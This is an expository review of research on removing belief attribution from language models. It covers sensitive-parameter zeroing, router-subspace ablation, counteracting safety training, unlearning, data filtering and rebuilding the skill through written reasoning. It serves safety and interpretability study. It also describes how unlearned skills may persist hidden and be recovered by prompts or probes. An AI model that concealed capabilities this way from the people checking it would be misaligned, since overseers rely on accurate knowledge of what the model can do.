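Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a model's parameters instead of its activations. For each parameter $\theta_i$, they used the average squared gradient to estimate how much a small change would raise the loss on $n$ stories about beliefs:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

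Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on story $j$. They selected the parameters with the highest values, leaving out any that also ranked highly on ordinary web text, hoping to preserve general language ability. They then set the selected parameters to the average of the other parameters in the same matrix. This changed at most 0.005% of the parameters, and in some models no more than 0.0002%.

When Wu and colleagues changed selected parameters, the average score on belief tests fell from 67% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 49% in Llama-3-8B. Changing random parameters had no comparable effect. They tried changing 25 different proportions of the parameters in each model and reported the one that lowered the score most, so a proportion fixed in advance would probably have produced a smaller drop.

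The tests included stories in which someone has a false belief and controls in which nobody does, for example because the label on a bag is correct. Averaging the published scores over the 14 models that use the standard position encoding gives this comparison:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with a false belief | 41% | 32% |
| Controls with no false belief | 63% | 50% |

Scores on true-belief and false-belief stories both fell by about a fifth, so the change was not specific to false beliefs. This is unsurprising, because both kinds of story were used to choose the parameters. One chat-tuned Qwen model even improved on stories about mislabelled containers, from 18.5% to 54.5%.

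The models also made more mistakes when Wu and colleagues asked them to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens, especially the longer ones. Most did worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects.

The researchers trace the damage to the way these models represent word order. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ then depends on the distance between them:

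$$\sum_m (q_i^{m})^{\top}\, M\big((j-i)\,\omega_m\big)\, k_j^{m}$$

In this formula, $q_i^m$ and $k_j^m$ are the $m$-th pairs of coordinates, $M$ is a rotation, and $\omega_m$ sets how fast that pair rotates. The sensitive parameters mainly affected the pairs with the strongest activations. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, apparently when it isn't needed elsewhere. Changing the sensitive parameters disturbed these heads too, shifting some of that attention to irrelevant words. The average for Jamba, a model without this encoding, rose from 61.8% to 63.4%.

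A lookback requires a query to find the right key earlier in the text, so this kind of damage should make a model worse both at saying what Nadia thinks and at finding what is in Box 6, though Wu and colleagues did not test the Box 6 prediction. Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, announced the study's publication in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. In the announcement, one of them suggests that models use patterns for tracking word positions and relationships to form internal "beliefs". A simpler explanation is that a model can't follow any story if it loses track of where the words are. The experiment supports the weak claim that belief attribution depends on more basic abilities, but the researchers did not isolate anything that belief attribution adds to them.

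### Removing the router

Steele, Wen and Han achieved a much more selective removal in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They removed the router, which selects whether the model gives the believed or the real colour, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies in its subspace:

$$h' = h - R^{\top}R\,h$$

The eight rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for questions about Anna's belief lowered accuracy on those questions from 0.956 to 0.000, and the model's answers shifted towards the cup's real colour. Removing the other question's router, or a random subspace of the same size, changed the results by less than 0.01. Likewise, accuracy on questions about the real colour fell from 1.000 to 0.022 only when the researchers removed the router for those questions. In Qwen2.5-7B,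 accuracy on belief questions fell from 0.60 to 0.00, but this is less informative because the model was often wrong before the removal.

This looks like removing $B \setminus S$. The model still has the real colour but gives it as everyone's belief, like a model that answers that Nadia's keys are in the bowl whoever the question is about. But the texts were short, they stated the belief outright, and every answer was a colour. Steele, Wen and Han report no tests of entity tracking, general knowledge or ordinary writing after the removal. They also removed the router only where the model answers the question. A permanent removal would have to work at every token of every text, where the same directions might have other uses.

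In the companion study, Steele and colleagues found one router shared by beliefs, hypotheticals and the past, which is a reason to expect that removing belief attribution would damage the other two. If models need that router for all three, then a model without it, told that a cup was blue yesterday and is red now, would answer "red" to questions about either day. It might also treat a hypothetical as fact. The transit designer has to compare networks that nobody has built, so it could track the existing stations perfectly and still be useless for planning new ones.

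The damage could also be smaller than this. The shared subspace was found in models with about 3 billion parameters, while the removal was done in models with about 7 billion, and nobody has shown that both involve the same subspace. Even if swapping a subspace changes a model's answer, the model may still be able to answer without that subspace. The obvious next step is to remove the belief router and test whether the model can still answer questions about films, hypotheticals and what was true yesterday.

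Removing one router may also leave some belief attribution in place. One Qwen model used a separate router for nested beliefs, so a model without the ordinary belief router might still infer what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Anyone trying to remove belief attribution entirely would have to find all the routers involved.

The usual way to find a direction in a model's activations is to average the activations in two conditions and take the difference. Steele and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, and adding the direction switched 48% of answers. Twenty random directions switched between 16% and 58%, so the effect was not specific to that direction. Intervening on a trained four-dimensional subspace switched every answer. Attention heads are another possible target. In all three models, different heads in later layers wrote the painted colour and the real colour into the answer. Disabling the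 heads for the painted colour might stop the model from giving answers that differ from reality, though probably for paintings as well as beliefs.

Even a complete set of routers would control only which value the model reads out. The believed colour would remain in the value slot, and the model might use it in other ways. Because models can store the value they report separately from the one they reason with, a model might stop saying that Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer but still predict that she will open it. The prediction matters more to someone worried about manipulation, so a test of removal should also check what the model predicts characters will do.

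### Models that deny having minds

Companies already train chat models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. This training could also affect belief attribution, because psychologists count attributing mental states to oneself as part of theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) counteracted the safety training of three small models. The models then attributed minds to themselves and other machines much more readily, but their scores on theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. A model that denies having a mind can therefore be just as good at working out what its user believes. The safety training also made the models attribute less mind to animals than people do.

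### Unlearning and filtered training data

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In their survey of these methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the aim as

$$p_u = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{p}\, D(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the output distribution of a model retrained without the data, $p_u$ is the closest to it that the method can get, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. For somebody's home address, it is fairly clear which documents the retrained model should not see. Belief attribution is a skill that helps with predicting novels, emails and court reports, so it is much less clear what $p^*$ would be.

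The standard method for removing knowledge is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. It can quickly ruin a model's general abilities, so researchers often combine it with ordinary training on text the model should still handle:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Ren and colleagues note that the two terms can pull the parameters in opposite directions. This conflict would be hard to avoid when removing belief attribution. If the text to forget includes Nadia looking for her keys in the drawer and the text to retain includes ordinary fiction, the first term would train the model not to attribute beliefs, while the second would train it to keep doing so, because attributing beliefs helps predict the text of almost every novel.

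Making the right answer less probable also doesn't ensure that the skill is gone. A model that reliably avoids the right answer, "drawer", has to work out that Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer. Ren and colleagues report growing evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge only suppress its effects. For example, after Feng and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers, their probes could still recover many of the right ones.

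Filtering removes the text before training, so it targets $p^*$ directly. It requires a new training run, but if the filter is good enough, the model has no hidden skill that later training or a clever prompt could bring back. It is hard to decide what to remove. A filter that looks for words like "thinks" would remove "Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer" but keep "Nadia came home and looked in the drawer", from which a model can learn much the same thing. Removing every passage whose next word depends on what somebody knows would take out most fiction and conversation, and the model would lose much of its usefulness.

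Kumar and Garrabrant suggested a more radical change of data: training an AI in computer-generated virtual environments. They thought such an AI would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Karvonen's chess network learned about people from their moves, which an AI couldn't do in environments without human players.

Computer code is an intermediate case. Further training on code improved several language models on the boxes task, so a model trained mainly on programs might learn to track state without learning much about beliefs. But code also contains comments, which programmers write by guessing what readers don't know. Predicting comments well therefore requires some estimate of what the programmer expected readers to believe. A developer could remove the comments from the training data, but this would make the model worse at explaining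 code.

A fair test of filtering would compare two models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, with the text filtered for only one of them. Besides the boxes task and false-belief stories, the test should include photographs, signposts and hypotheticals. If the filtered model failed only on beliefs, that would be strong evidence that a model can track state well without attributing beliefs. If it also failed on hypotheticals, the two abilities might share machinery, or the filter might have removed many of the texts that contain hypotheticals.

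### Rebuilding belief attribution from state tracking

A model that still tracks state well might be able to rebuild part of what it lost. Sclar and colleagues' program turned questions about beliefs into questions about places by keeping only the events a character had witnessed. A model that reasons in writing could do the same for Nadia. It would list the events, mark those that happened while she was in the room, and find the last location of the keys in the marked events. These steps require only tracking locations and the order of events, so removing a belief router should not prevent them.

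Something would have to make the model go through these steps, such as a prompt or further training on tasks that reward predicting people. The method would also be slow, and it would fail when someone's beliefs depend on more than which events they witnessed, as when Nadia is in the room but absorbed in a phone call. It would at least leave a written record of the model working out what Nadia knows, which a person checking the system could read.
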